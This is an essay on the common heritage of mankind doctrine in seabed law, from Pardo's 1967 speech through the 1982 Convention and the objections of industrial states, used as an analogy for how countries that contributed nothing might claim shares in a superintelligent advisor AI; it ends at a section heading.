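# The common heritage of mankind doctrine and a superintelligent advisor

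## What is the common heritage principle, and what is a superintelligent advisor?

The common heritage of mankind is a principle of international law for places and resources outside any one state's territory. No state or company may claim them. States must manage them together and share the benefits with all of humanity, including countries that did not help develop them. The principle took shape in the late 1960s, in debates about minerals on the deep ocean floor. States wrote it into a 1979 treaty on the Moon and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Newer treaties use "humankind" instead of "mankind".

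A similar dispute over shares could arise about an AI system. Suppose two or three governments and a few companies build one that answers questions about medicine, engineering or military strategy far better than the best human experts. A country that contributed no money, chips or engineers asks for a share. No contract or treaty entitles it to one, and it has little to offer in exchange. It could appeal to charity or fairness, or argue that the system belongs in some sense to everyone, much as Malta once argued about the seabed.

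### From Pardo's speech to the 1970 Declaration

Malta became independent in 1964 and sent Arvid Pardo to the United Nations as its first ambassador. In August 1967, Malta's Permanent Mission asked the General Assembly to discuss the ocean floor in its *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967). Malta feared that technologically advanced countries would divide the seabed among themselves and put military installations on it. It proposed a treaty that would prohibit national appropriation of the seabed, reserve it for peaceful purposes, and use the net financial benefits mainly to develop poor countries. An international agency would hold the area as a trustee for all countries.

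Pardo made the case on 1 November 1967, in a speech that took up the whole morning of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). Much of it concerned manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore that lie loose on the ocean floor. Pardo took his figures from a book by John Mero, who estimated that the nodules of the Pacific held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with about 100 years in known reserves on land. A ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process, and would contain metal worth $40 to $100.

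Pardo added that the law favoured whoever arrived first. A state could acquire unclaimed land by occupying it, and the more remote the land, the less control the state had to show. President Truman had already claimed the resources of the United States' continental shelf by proclamation in 1945. Pardo expected a scramble for the ocean floor larger than the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia, in which "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". His economic forecasts relied heavily on one author, but his argument does not depend on exact tonnages, only on a valuable resource being about to come within reach, a small number of states being able to reach it, and the law letting them keep it.

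Pardo began by reading out a complaint already made by a member of the US House of Representatives, who called the United States a "paying member" of the UN and demanded to know who had put Malta up to the proposal. The representative also warned that new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone had developed the means to mine.

The phrase "common heritage" predates Pardo, who quoted a July 1967 resolution in which the World Peace Through Law Conference, a gathering of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges, had applied it to the high seas. Wolfrum's *The Principle of the Common Heritage of Mankind* (1983) records that a month earlier, Ambassador Aldo Cocca had described outer space to a UN committee as the common property of mankind. According to Taylor's *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, Pardo wanted the principle to cover the whole ocean, including the fish and the water, but he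 narrowed his proposal to the seabed because he knew that powerful states would reject the rest.

The UN General Assembly set up a committee of 35 states to study the matter and made it permanent a year later, with 42 members. On 17 December 1970, the Assembly passed Resolution 2749, the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970), by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The declaration's first paragraph says that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. The second bars states and persons from appropriating any part of it. Later paragraphs call for an international regime under a treaty of universal character, and for states to share the benefits equitably, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries.

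For a country that has contributed nothing, it matters that no clause in the text ties a state's share to what that state has spent or built. It also matters that the Assembly left the size of an equitable share to the future treaty.

The Declaration's legal effect is debatable. In her introduction to *The Common Heritage* (1975), a collection of Pardo's speeches, the ocean affairs writer Elisabeth Mann Borgese credited the Assembly with making the principle a norm of international law. That is generous, because Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states, and this one anticipated a treaty that had not yet been negotiated.

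### The five elements

Lawyers usually break the principle into five elements: nobody may appropriate the resource, states manage it together, everyone shares the benefits, it is used only for peaceful purposes, and it is passed on to later generations in good condition.

The ban on appropriation was the least novel of these for the seabed. Wolfrum pointed out that states had already given up claims of sovereignty there under the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas. He considered it revolutionary that mankind as a whole would now decide what happens to the minerals. Pardo preferred the word "heritage" to "property" for a related reason. Roman law allows an owner to misuse a thing as well as use it, and Pardo wanted a right of use that did not include a right to spoil.

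The drafters of the seabed regime created an international agency for common management, but Wolfrum thought the common heritage principle did not require one. Individual states could administer the heritage, provided that each acted as an organ of the international community and not on its own account. On that reading, a government could run a common heritage resource as a trustee.

The shared benefits include technology and scientific knowledge as well as money. Taylor reported that developing countries tend to see benefit sharing as central to a fair distribution of wealth, while industrial countries and companies tend to see it as a possible deterrent to investment. States disagreed less over peaceful use. Most developing countries and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military activity on the seabed, while others wanted to ban only aggressive activity.

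The fifth element has the least support in the 1970 text, in which the Assembly called for protecting the marine environment but did not mention future generations. Wolfrum inferred a duty to them from the word "heritage". Pardo spoke of an obligation to pass on values as well as resources.

Other lawyers list the elements differently. Goonesekere (2023), in *International Treaty Negotiations*, included a duty to cooperate among the core elements and treated the ban on unilateral exploitation as part of the general idea. Taylor found no concise definition that everyone agrees on, because the principle's content changes with the resource and the treaty that applies it.

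The deeper disagreement is over whether the common heritage principle has become customary international law. A treaty binds the states that join it, but customary law, which grows out of consistent practice that states accept as obligatory, can also bind states that have not signed a treaty. Wolfrum argued in 1983 that the principle had become custom for areas outside national jurisdiction, but concluded that it did not by itself stop a state from mining the seabed outside the Convention. Hobe (1998), in *Common Heritage of Mankind*, recalled that the idea had been in vogue in the 1970s and 1980s and asked whether it was now outdated in space law.

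Goonesekere called it controversial whether the principle is customary international law, but found new evidence that it is in the treaty on high-seas biodiversity that UN members adopted in 2023. A 2019 draft omitted the principle, and developing countries and China pressed until it was restored. The United States opposed including it in the provisions on marine genetic resources. Near-universal support for the treaty is some evidence of custom, though states can back a guiding principle in one treaty without accepting it as a general rule. Taylor reported that international lawyers tend to regard uses of the principle beyond the sea and the Moon as political and aspirational.

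Support for the principle has also depended on whose resources it would cover. In 1992 developing countries refused to include it in the Convention on Biological Diversity because they thought it threatened their sovereign rights over the plants and animals in their own territories. Advanced AI systems run in data centres within national territory, so the principle would not cover them even if Wolfrum is right that it is customary law. A country that invoked common heritage over such a system would be proposing new law by analogy, and would first have to show that the five elements fit something people have made.

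### How it differs from neighbouring ideas

Long before 1967, lawyers had terms for things that no state owns. Kiss (1985), in *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, distinguished two that people often confuse. A *res nullius* belongs to whoever takes it first. The classic example is wild game, since whoever shoots a deer owns it. A *res communis* is open to everyone's use, but nobody may appropriate it. The standard example is the high seas, where any country may sail or fish.

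Fishing shows how the two rules combine. The sea stays common, but the fish belong to whoever catches them. A country with no fleet therefore has a right to fish but gets none of the catch. The common heritage principle departs from both rules. Where it applies, as it does to seabed minerals, a country that extracts nothing still has a claim on the proceeds.

The legal status of outer space is closer to that of the high seas than its legal language suggests. In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states agreed that the exploration and use of space should benefit all countries and be "the province of all mankind", and that they would not appropriate any of it. But Kiss observed that they set up no common management for space as a whole and did not reserve it for peaceful purposes, since the treaty bans only nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. Kiss concluded that space was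 a *res communis* and fell short of common heritage. A company that sells photographs of farmland taken from orbit, for example, can keep the money. In 1979, states tried to go further for the Moon, with little success.

In economics, a global public good is one that is neither rival nor excludable and whose benefits reach across the world. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be kept from using it. The eradication of smallpox is an example, since one country's freedom from the disease takes nothing from its neighbours, and no country can be shut out of a world without smallpox. The term describes these properties but doesn't specify who owns the good or who should pay for it. Seabed nodules are the best-known case of common heritage, but they are not a public good, because a nodule that one company has lifted is gone for all the others.

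### The advisor and the claims on it

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) defines machine superintelligence as "general artificial intelligence greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". A superintelligent advisor, also called an oracle in the literature, would use this ability only to answer questions, which it would do far better than the best human experts. It would take no actions of its own, so people would have to decide whether to follow its advice and then carry it out.

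Control of a superintelligent advisor would matter because almost all other work depends on good answers. Bostrom and colleagues expected superintelligent machines to speed up work in medicine, energy and many other fields, and to raise economic growth, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. They had in mind machines that also do the work, so an advisor alone might achieve less. Whoever controlled the advisor could choose which patients, armies or firms received its answers first.

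A contributor is a state or company that supplies money, chips, staff or technology to build the advisor. All other states and companies are non-contributors, including a country whose only input was training text written by its citizens.

Such a country might make three different claims. A benefit claim seeks a share of the gains, such as part of the revenue from a drug that the advisor designed. An access claim seeks permission to ask the advisor the country's own questions, perhaps about a crop disease that no contributor has reason to study. A governance claim seeks a say in how the advisor is run, including which questions it should refuse. A country could win one claim without the others. For example, it could receive a yearly payment but never be allowed to ask anything, or have cheap access that the operator can withdraw at will.

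All three have some basis in the Declaration of 1970, in which the UN General Assembly called for equitable sharing of benefits, a seabed open to use by all states without discrimination, and international machinery to run the regime. Developing countries also tried to apply the heritage language to technology. In negotiations on a code of conduct for technology transfer, the Group of 77, their bloc at the UN, proposed a preamble that called technology "part of universal human heritage" and asserted that all countries had a right of access to it. The draft code of May 1980, which Wolfrum compared with that proposal, omits the heritage phrase and replaces the right of access with a right of all peoples to benefit from advances in science and technology.

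How much each claim would take from the contributors depends partly on rivalry and excludability. An answer is not rival, because once the advisor has worked out how to make a vaccine, a hundred countries can use the recipe as easily as one. It is excludable for as long as the operator keeps it secret. Computing time is both rival and excludable, because chips working on one country's question cannot work on another's at the same moment, and the operator decides who may log in. Publishing an answer to everyone therefore uses no more computing time than giving it to a single client, but every question a non-contributor asks takes time from someone else.

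## What did the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention promise to states that contributed nothing?

In the 1970 Declaration, the UN General Assembly called on states to share the seabed's wealth equitably and left the details to a future treaty. States negotiated that treaty from 1973 to 1982 and concluded it at Montego Bay, Jamaica, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. United Nations (1982) gives the text as signed. The seabed rules are in Part XI, in Annex III, which covers mining contracts, and in Annex IV, which sets up an international mining company. Industrial states obtained major changes in July 1994, four months before the Convention came into force, so the seabed regime never operated in its original form.

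The 1982 Convention gave non-contributors some claims to benefits, access (the right to mine) and governance. Contributors are the states and companies that put money, ships or technology into seabed mining.

### Ownership

In the Convention, "the Area" means the seabed beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* (Articles 136 to 149) opens with a one-sentence declaration that the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind.

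Article 137 gives that declaration its legal effect. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. Other states must not recognise such a claim. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, acts on mankind's behalf. Every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the Authority. By March 2026 it had 171 members, made up of 170 states and the European Union, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

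Nobody can buy or sell the minerals while they lie on the seabed. Under Annex III, Article 1, a miner working under the Authority's rules owns the minerals once it recovers them, and can then sell them. The miner needs a contract from the Authority before it starts, and owes the Authority money afterwards.

Article 140 requires that mining benefit mankind as a whole, wherever a state lies and whether or not it has a coast. The Authority must give particular consideration to developing states and to peoples that have not yet gained independence. States do not have to invest to qualify. But the duty applies "as specifically provided for in this Part", so a country that wants a share must also point to a more specific rule.

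### The right to mine

Negotiators disagreed about who should do the mining. One side wanted to give almost all of it to the Enterprise, a mining company the Authority would own, and to let others mine only until the Enterprise could do it alone. The main industrial powers, which had the technology, wanted a secure and permanent right to mine on the same conditions as the Enterprise. The European Commission (1977) reported that the debate had become so polarised that the conference made little if any progress at its fifth session.

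The Enterprise was then a fairly new idea. The International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the “Enterprise” under the United Nations Convention* (2002) traces it to a working paper that 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries submitted in 1971. In 1969, the UN Secretary-General had studied what an international seabed agency might do. The study concluded that giving such an agency sole rights would fit some versions of the common heritage idea, but that the idea was also compatible with other arrangements.

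The negotiators agreed in Article 153 that the Enterprise may mine, and so may states that are parties to the Convention, their state enterprises, and private companies that a party sponsors. Every operator needs a written plan of work approved by the Council, the Authority's 36-state executive body. For everyone except the Enterprise, the plan is a contract that grants an exclusive right to the site and security of tenure.

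A party to the Convention that has never spent anything on seabed mining can apply for a contract on the same terms as an industrial power. But it must show that it has the money and technical ability to do the work, so the right to apply is of little use to a poor country.

The Authority also had to take applications in order of arrival, which favoured whoever was ready first. To keep room for latecomers, the drafters limited how much one state could hold or sponsor. The Authority could refuse a new nodule site if the state's holdings would then exceed 30 per cent (120,000 square kilometres) of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around the site. It could also refuse if the state already held 2 per cent of all the seabed open to ordinary contractors. In either case, it could still approve the site if it found that the state would not monopolise mining or shut other parties out.

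### Dividing a site in two

The drafters went further with the reserved area, a mine site that a contractor finds and surveys but cannot keep. Under Annex III, Article 8, an applicant proposes a site large and rich enough for two mines, divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hands over all its data on both. The Authority then has 45 days to decide which part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing states. The applicant mines the other part under contract.

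Suppose the applicant's surveys suggest the site holds $10 billion worth of metal. If it divides the site into two parts worth $5 billion each, it keeps $5 billion whichever part the Authority reserves. If one part is worth $7 billion and the other $3 billion, the Authority can reserve the richer part and leave the applicant with $3 billion. A selfish applicant therefore has reason to divide the site equally, because that makes the less valuable part worth as much as possible.

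Mathematicians call this method divide-and-choose, and parents use it when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Divide-and-Choose* introduces the method with the seabed rule, but it describes the Enterprise as choosing the site, whereas Annex III gives that task to the Authority.

The argument depends on both sides valuing the two parts the same way, but an applicant that has spent years surveying a site knows far more about it than the Authority does. Suppose it knows that the northern part holds $6 billion and the southern part $4 billion, but submits data that show $4.9 billion and $5.1 billion. The Authority reserves the south, and the applicant keeps the better site. The drafters guarded against this by requiring data on mapping, sampling, the abundance of nodules and their metal content. The Authority could also take another 45 days to have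 an independent expert check that the applicant had submitted all the required data, but this check would not necessarily expose false figures.

An applicant could also gain without lying. Macmillan notes that the chooser has the advantage when neither side knows the other's preferences, but a divider who knows what the chooser wants may do better. For example, an applicant whose machines work best on flat ground could offer one flat part and one rough part with slightly more metal. If the Authority looks mainly at metal content, it will reserve the rough part and leave the applicant the flat one.

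The reserved area gives a developing country a site that a contractor has already paid to prospect, which a right to mine alone would not. Prospecting is expensive, and *Sharing benefits of the common heritage of mankind* (Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde, 2016) describes a site that a developing state can explore and mine without the cost and effort of finding it.

The Enterprise has the first right to mine each reserved area. If it declines, a developing state, or a company that such a state sponsors and controls, may apply. Once a developing state gives notice that it wants an area, the Enterprise must decide within a reasonable time. A developing state therefore qualifies because of its stage of development, regardless of what it has spent. Jaeckel and colleagues point out, however, that the seabed regime does not define a developing state. An industrial state cannot apply for a reserved area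 by itself, but it can enter one as the Enterprise's partner in a joint venture.

### The Enterprise

Most developing countries had no prospect of opening a mine four kilometres under water, even on a site that someone else had surveyed. The Enterprise was meant to mine on their behalf. Under Annex IV, it could explore and mine the Area, and transport, process and sell the minerals. It could also borrow money, sign contracts and form joint ventures.

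The Authority's Assembly, in which every member has a seat, would elect the Enterprise's 15-member governing board, taking fair geographical spread into account. Board members would serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from governments. The Assembly would set general policy and the Council could issue directives, but the Enterprise would otherwise run its own operations on "sound commercial principles".

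Seabed mining needs a great deal of capital before it earns anything. The UN Secretary-General's 1969 study mentioned sums of perhaps $100 million. Under Annex IV, the Enterprise would get enough to open one mine, process and market its metals, and cover its first administrative costs. All parties to the Convention would lend it half of the money without interest and guarantee its borrowing of the other half. Each party's share of the loans and guarantees would follow the scale that the UN uses for its regular budget, under which rich countries pay most.

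If the first mine cost $1 billion, for example, the parties would lend $500 million and guarantee another $500 million. A state with a 25 per cent share of the UN budget would lend $125 million and guarantee the same amount. A state with a 0.01 per cent share would lend $50,000 and guarantee another $50,000. Even the poorest parties would contribute, but a larger loan did not give a state a larger claim on the profits.

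The profits would have taken a long time to arrive. The Enterprise could keep all its net income until it was self-supporting, for up to ten years after it began commercial production. After that, the Assembly would decide how much the Enterprise should hold in reserve, and the rest would go to the Authority.

The Enterprise also could not help poor countries by selling them cheap metal, because Annex IV, Article 12 required it to sell without discrimination and prohibited "non-commercial discounts". A country that could not afford nickel would benefit from the Enterprise only through its share of the proceeds, or through work and training.

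### Technology

The Enterprise would also need machines that only a few companies had. Article 144 requires the Authority to acquire seabed technology and promote its transfer to developing states, and requires the parties to cooperate. It covers training as well as equipment, but puts no duty on any particular company.

Annex III, Article 5 required any company seeking a contract to promise that it would supply its mining technology to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asked. Technology included manuals, designs, training and advice, and the legal right to use them. The promise lasted until the Enterprise had been in commercial production for ten years. If a contractor broke it, the Authority could fine the contractor or suspend or end its contract.

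This was a forced sale, but the Enterprise had to pay a fair commercial price and could invoke the promise only if it could not buy equally good technology on the open market. If the Enterprise and the contractor disagreed about the price, either could go to arbitration. If the arbitrators found the price too high, the contractor had 45 days to make a better offer.

The duty also affected companies that had no contract with the Authority. Suppose a contractor wanted to use a collecting vehicle that an engineering firm had designed and did not sell on the open market. The contractor could not use the vehicle in the Area until the firm gave written assurance that it would license the design to the Enterprise on request. The firm could refuse, but it would lose the contractor's business.

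Developing states had a narrower version of the same right. A state that applied for a reserved area could ask for technology from the contractor that had surveyed it, as long as the Enterprise had not already asked that contractor and the technology would not pass to a third country. Contractors also had to train people from developing states and let them take part in the work. These were all rights of access, and a country did not have to offer any technology in return. In 1994, industrial states removed the requirement to sell technology.

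### The money

Under Annex III, Article 13, a company paid $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year once its contract began. When commercial production started, it could choose between two larger payments. The first was a charge on the market value of its metal, at 5 per cent for the first ten years and 12 per cent after that. The second combined a smaller charge, of 2 per cent at first and usually 4 per cent later, with a share of the company's profits from the mining stage. That share ranged from 35 to 70 per cent, and rose with the rate of return and after the company had recovered its costs.

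Take a company that sells $500 million of metal a year and has invested $1 billion, a quarter of it in mining and the rest in transport and processing. The charge on sales alone would cost it $25 million a year in the first decade. If it chose to share profits, it would pay $10 million on its sales plus an amount that depended on the year:

| | Modest year | Good year |
|---|---|---|
| Net proceeds | $100 million | $250 million |
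| Quarter that counts as mining profit | $25 million | $62.5 million |
| Return on the $250 million invested in mining | 10% | 25% |
| Authority's share of mining profit | $8.75 million | $25.6 million |
| Total, with the charge on sales | $18.75 million | $35.6 million |

In the good year, the Authority takes 35 per cent of the first $25 million of mining profit, 42.5 per cent of the next $25 million, and 50 per cent of the remaining $12.5 million.

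Jaeckel and colleagues observe that a charge on production brings in money whether or not a mine is profitable, while payments that depend on profit may bring in little or nothing when markets are weak. The 1982 text let the contractor choose between the two, so a contractor that expected a poor return could leave the Authority with more of the risk.

Not all of this money would reach the countries that had contributed nothing. Under Article 173, the Authority had to pay its administrative costs first. It could then share out what was left, give it to the Enterprise, or use it to compensate developing countries that seabed mining had harmed.

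The Convention also does not set the size of any country's share. Article 160 lets the Assembly approve rules for equitable sharing and decide on the payments, with particular regard to the interests and needs of developing states. But the Assembly can only approve rules that the Council has recommended, or send them back for reconsideration. Article 161 requires the Council to agree on its recommendation by consensus, with no member formally objecting. A country with no mining industry therefore has a claim to benefits in principle, but any one of the 36 Council members can hold up the rules that would determine its payment.

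If the Authority's legal and technical experts recommended a plan of work for a new mine and a member objected, the Council could reject the plan only by consensus, not counting the state behind the application. A single member could therefore stop the Council from rejecting a mine, just as it could block a formula for sharing the proceeds. The Council also needed consensus to adopt the mining regulations, but once it had adopted them, companies could start mining before states had agreed on how to share the money.

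### Protection for mining countries on land

Developing countries that depended on exports of metals such as copper or cobalt stood to lose income if seabed mining pushed down prices. Article 151 was meant to protect them by limiting seabed production for up to 25 years, beginning five years before the first planned commercial mine.

The Convention set the limit on seabed production in tonnes of nickel and tied it to growth in world demand. Seabed miners could supply all the growth from the five years before production began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. To smooth out good and bad years, the Authority would calculate growth from a trend line through the previous 15 years of nickel consumption. If the trend was below 3 per cent a year, the Authority would use 3 per cent, though an overall cap still applied.

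Suppose that, on the trend line, the world uses 800,000 tonnes of nickel in the year before the ceiling takes effect, 1 million tonnes in the year before production starts, and 1.25 million tonnes five years later. The ceiling for that last year is the first increase, 200,000 tonnes, plus 60 per cent of the second, 250,000 tonnes, which makes 350,000 tonnes. The Convention reserved 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise and limited each plan of work to 46,500 tonnes a year. The remaining 312,000 tonnes would have left room for six mines of the largest permitted size.

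If prices or exports fell despite the production limit, the Assembly had to set up a system of compensation or provide other help for developing countries that suffered serious harm. This is also a benefit claim, since a copper exporter could seek help for its losses even if it had never invested in the seabed. But non-contributors' interests differed, and a poor country with no mines of its own gained nothing from the limit and might lose by it, because fewer seabed mines meant less money to share.

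### Votes and the review conference

Each member of the Authority has one vote in the Assembly, which decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. A landlocked country with no mining industry therefore has the same vote as a country whose companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on exploration. Members must still pay dues based on the UN scale, and a state that falls far enough behind loses its vote under Article 184.

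The Council is less equal than the Assembly. The Convention reserves four of its 36 seats for states chosen from the eight with the largest investments in seabed mining, four for large consumers or importers of the metals, four for major exporters, and six for developing states with special interests, such as those with large populations or no coast. The Assembly fills the other 18 to balance the regions of the world. Only four seats therefore depend on having contributed, but the Council must decide by consensus how to share the proceeds, so any state holding one of those seats can block a decision.

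Non-contributors might have gained the most power at the review conference under Article 155. The Assembly had to call it 15 years after commercial mining began, to consider whether the system had benefited mankind as a whole, whether anyone had monopolised the seabed, and whether states had shared the proceeds fairly. The conference would first seek consensus on any changes to the mining system. If it had not reached agreement after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments during the following year. Once three-quarters had ratified them, they would bind every party, including those that had voted against them. With 160 parties, 120 could change the rules for the other 40, even if those 40 included every state with a mining company.

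Amendments from the conference could not affect rights under existing contracts, so a company that had already started to mine would keep its terms. The conference also had to preserve the common heritage principle, and Jaeckel and colleagues note that Article 311 protects that principle from amendment.

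## Why did industrial states resist, and what did they change?

When Ronald Reagan became US president in January 1981, the Convention was nearly complete. The new administration reassigned most of the diplomats who had negotiated it and spent a year reviewing the draft. On 29 January 1982, Reagan accepted most of the draft but set six conditions for the rules on seabed mining (Reagan Library, 1982). The treaty must not deter mining. It must assure access for qualified companies and give states a say that reflected their interests and financial contributions. It must not bind the United States to amendments without the Senate's approval, or set bad precedents for other international organisations. Finally, it must be likely to win the Senate's approval, which Reagan thought ruled out forced technology transfers and funding for national liberation movements.

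Britain and West Germany raised many of the same objections. Like the United States, they had no quarrel with the rules on navigation.

### The objections and the replies

The limit on seabed production divided countries that bought metal from countries that sold it. James Malone, who led the US delegation, told a congressional committee in February 1982 that the draft had a "protectionist bias" and would deter mining, in testimony reproduced in the archive document *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention*. Northcutt Ely, a Washington lawyer who testified in June at the request of an ocean industry association, treated the limit as a threat to national security. In his statement, included in the Reagan Library's *Law of the Sea (07/18/1982-08/12/1982)* (1982), he put US dependence on foreign manganese, cobalt and nickel at 99 to 100 per cent. The price of cobalt had risen from less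 than $5 a pound to $50 or more when an invasion of Zaire interrupted exports.

Some developing countries that mined these metals on land were uneasy even though the draft included a limit. The chairman of the committee on seabed mining told the United Nations that they wanted a study to begin before they felt the full impact. Malone did not criticise them for protecting their exports, but thought the United States had no reason to help them.

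Malone objected to a "forced sale" of technology, one of America's greatest assets. Ely added that a company might be unable to comply, because the owner of a machine might refuse to license it to the Enterprise or the US government might forbid the transfer. Ely thought the government might do so because he expected Warsaw Pact countries to have seats on the Enterprise's board. In either case, the company could not use the machine on the seabed. In a letter from 10 Downing Street (1982), Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher gave technology transfer as an example of the precedents in the Convention that she found unsatisfactory.

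The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, replied in a draft resolution that the gap in marine technology would otherwise widen and endanger the foundations of the new regime (Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session*, 1982). But the resolution asked for training and aid, so it did not really defend the forced sale. A better defence was that the Convention already allowed such sales only at a fair price and only when the Enterprise could not buy the technology elsewhere.

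Mining companies also disliked paying for a competitor. Ely complained that the Authority would regulate and charge private companies while owning their competitor, the Enterprise, which would pay no tax. Malone feared that private companies would have to enter joint ventures to survive, and that the Enterprise might gain a monopoly.

The Conference tried to reassure companies that had already spent money on exploration. In a separate resolution, it promised these "pioneer investors" access to nodule sites. Ely thought the promise was worth little, because a pioneer would still have to obey all the other rules and explore the Enterprise's site at cost plus 10 per cent.

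Some developing states thought the Conference had already conceded too much. In the United Nations' *159th Plenary meeting* (1982), Iran's delegate doubted that the richest countries' investments would benefit all mankind, and complained that a cut-off date of 1 January 1983 shut out latecomers. In the United Nations' *177a. sesión* (1982), Sierra Leone's delegate had understood that the Enterprise would compete on an equal footing, but thought the resolution put it at a disadvantage and made national mining laws legitimate again.

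The voting rules caused another dispute. Ely pointed out that the United States, with 226 million people, would have one vote in an Assembly of about 155 states, the same as San Marino, with 21,000. The Convention reserved three Council seats for the Soviet bloc but none for the United States by name. In spring 1982, the Conference added a seat, intended for the United States, for the largest consumer of seabed metals. Ely replied that the Soviet Union used more manganese than any other country and might claim the seat.

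The complaint about the Assembly was somewhat overstated, because the Council's consensus rules limited what a majority could do about money or mines. The complaint was stronger on production permits, because a company needed one before it could start mining, and under the production limit there might not be enough for every applicant.

Fiji's delegate answered that the United States had helped to write these compromises. The Conference had already lost a year while the US government reviewed the draft, and could hardly change course after ten years of work. Peru was willing to consider changes, provided they preserved the principles of the 1970 Declaration and the main features of the mining system.

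The objection to amendments was partly constitutional. The US Senate must approve treaties, but the review conference could adopt an amendment that bound the United States even if the Senate rejected it. In Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, Foreign Office minister Malcolm Rifkind warned that a majority could one day ban all private mining. Defenders of the draft pointed out that a state could withdraw from the treaty. Malone thought the right to withdraw was inadequate for a country whose companies had already invested heavily.

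In February 1982, Malone objected to a two-thirds majority for amendments, and by June the adopted text required three-quarters. The higher threshold made unwelcome amendments less likely, but a state could still be bound by rules it had refused.

The Convention extended benefits to peoples without independence, and Reagan also objected that national liberation movements, such as the Palestine Liberation Organization, might share in them. Iran's delegate replied that the seabed belonged to all mankind, including people under colonial rule, and that liberation movements represented those people internationally. This follows naturally from the common heritage principle, because mankind includes people who have no state.

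Several governments worried that the seabed rules would set a precedent. Rifkind agreed with a Conservative colleague who had warned of an international authority for Antarctica and another for space. The West German government told its parliament that the rules were a problem above all as a precedent for other parts of the world economy (Deutscher Bundestag, *Tiefseebergbau*, 1985).

Malone (1983), in *The United States and the Law of the Sea After UNCLOS III*, rejected both the reasoning behind the common heritage principle and its possible spread. He denied that every nation owned an undivided share of the seabed and could therefore claim part of the wealth that others had produced from it. He argued that the nodules would have no economic value without the miners' efforts, so a country that contributed nothing was owed nothing. But the miners' efforts better justify paying them well than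 letting them take sites they do not own.

Malone associated the Convention with the New International Economic Order, a 1970s programme for redistributing the world's wealth. The Group of 77 openly made the same connection in its 1982 resolution, which described the Convention as a contribution to a "just and equitable international economic order". Western governments had reason to fear a precedent, because many of the Convention's supporters hoped to set one.

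### The vote of April 1982

The Conference had hoped to adopt the Convention by consensus. On 30 April 1982, its last day of negotiation, the Group of 77 offered to accept compromises that went further than it liked if nobody called for a vote. According to the United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982), the Conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, then read out a letter from the US delegation asking for one. Canada tried to revive proposals from 11 countries that had sought a compromise. Koh said he wished the United States had taken more interest in those proposals a few weeks earlier.

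The Conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg abstained, along with Thailand and nine members of the Soviet bloc. France, Canada and Japan voted in favour (Heritage Foundation, *The Law of the Sea Treaty*, 1982).

On 9 July, Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the Convention (Reagan Library, 1982). He added that the countries that had opposed it or abstained accounted for more than 60 per cent of the world's output and more than 60 per cent of contributions to the UN. But those countries did not share a position. The Eastern European states had abstained because they thought the Conference had given the United States too much, and in September the Soviet Union told the United Nations that it would sign.

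The United States then tried to persuade its allies to oppose the treaty. In October, Donald Rumsfeld went to Paris and London as Reagan's special envoy (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. call to reject Sea Treaty*). On 30 December, Reagan refused to fund the commission preparing the Authority's rules (Reagan, 1982, *Statement on the Withholding of United States Funds*).

The campaign had mixed results. On 10 December 1982, the first day for signatures, 119 states signed the Convention. Britain and West Germany decided against signing in late 1984. Belgium, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands signed, but the West German government reported that the five would not ratify until they saw the outcome of further negotiations. States could not sign only part of the Convention, so a government that would not accept the seabed rules had to stay out of it entirely.

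### Mining laws outside the treaty

Several industrial states had already prepared an alternative. The United States passed a law in 1980 that let it license American companies to mine the deep seabed, and Britain passed one in 1981. France, West Germany and the Soviet Union also had such laws by spring 1982.

Under national licensing, an American company and a French one could survey the same field of nodules and each get a licence from its own government. Both licences would be valid at home, but neither company could keep the other out. On 2 September 1982, the United States, Britain, France and West Germany therefore agreed to consult each other before issuing licences and to encourage companies to settle overlapping claims.

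The companies reached settlements in 1983. On 3 August 1984, the same four states, along with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, signed the *Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters* (1984). Each promised not to license a site covered by an earlier application to another member. According to a clause in the Marine Mammal Commission's copy of the text, the agreement did not change their positions on the Convention. Five of the eight also signed the Convention.

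Lord Belstead, a British minister, told the House of Lords in May 1982 that such laws and agreements were interim arrangements and did not challenge the common heritage principle (Hansard, 1982). This is hard to accept as a description of their effect, because a few governments were dividing up sites after agreeing in 1970 that no state could appropriate them.

The arrangement was also less secure than a treaty with worldwide membership. The eight states could promise not to license rivals on one another's sites, but they could not stop anyone else from doing so. In the Commons debate of December 1982, Denis Healey, for the Labour opposition, asked whether any company would spend hundreds of millions of pounds in defiance of the Convention.

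Developing states could therefore offer a legal title that the whole world would recognise, while industrial states had the money and the machines. The West German government predicted in 1985 that nobody could finance the Enterprise or the Authority without the industrial states, and that the majority would make concessions if it wanted a system that worked.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

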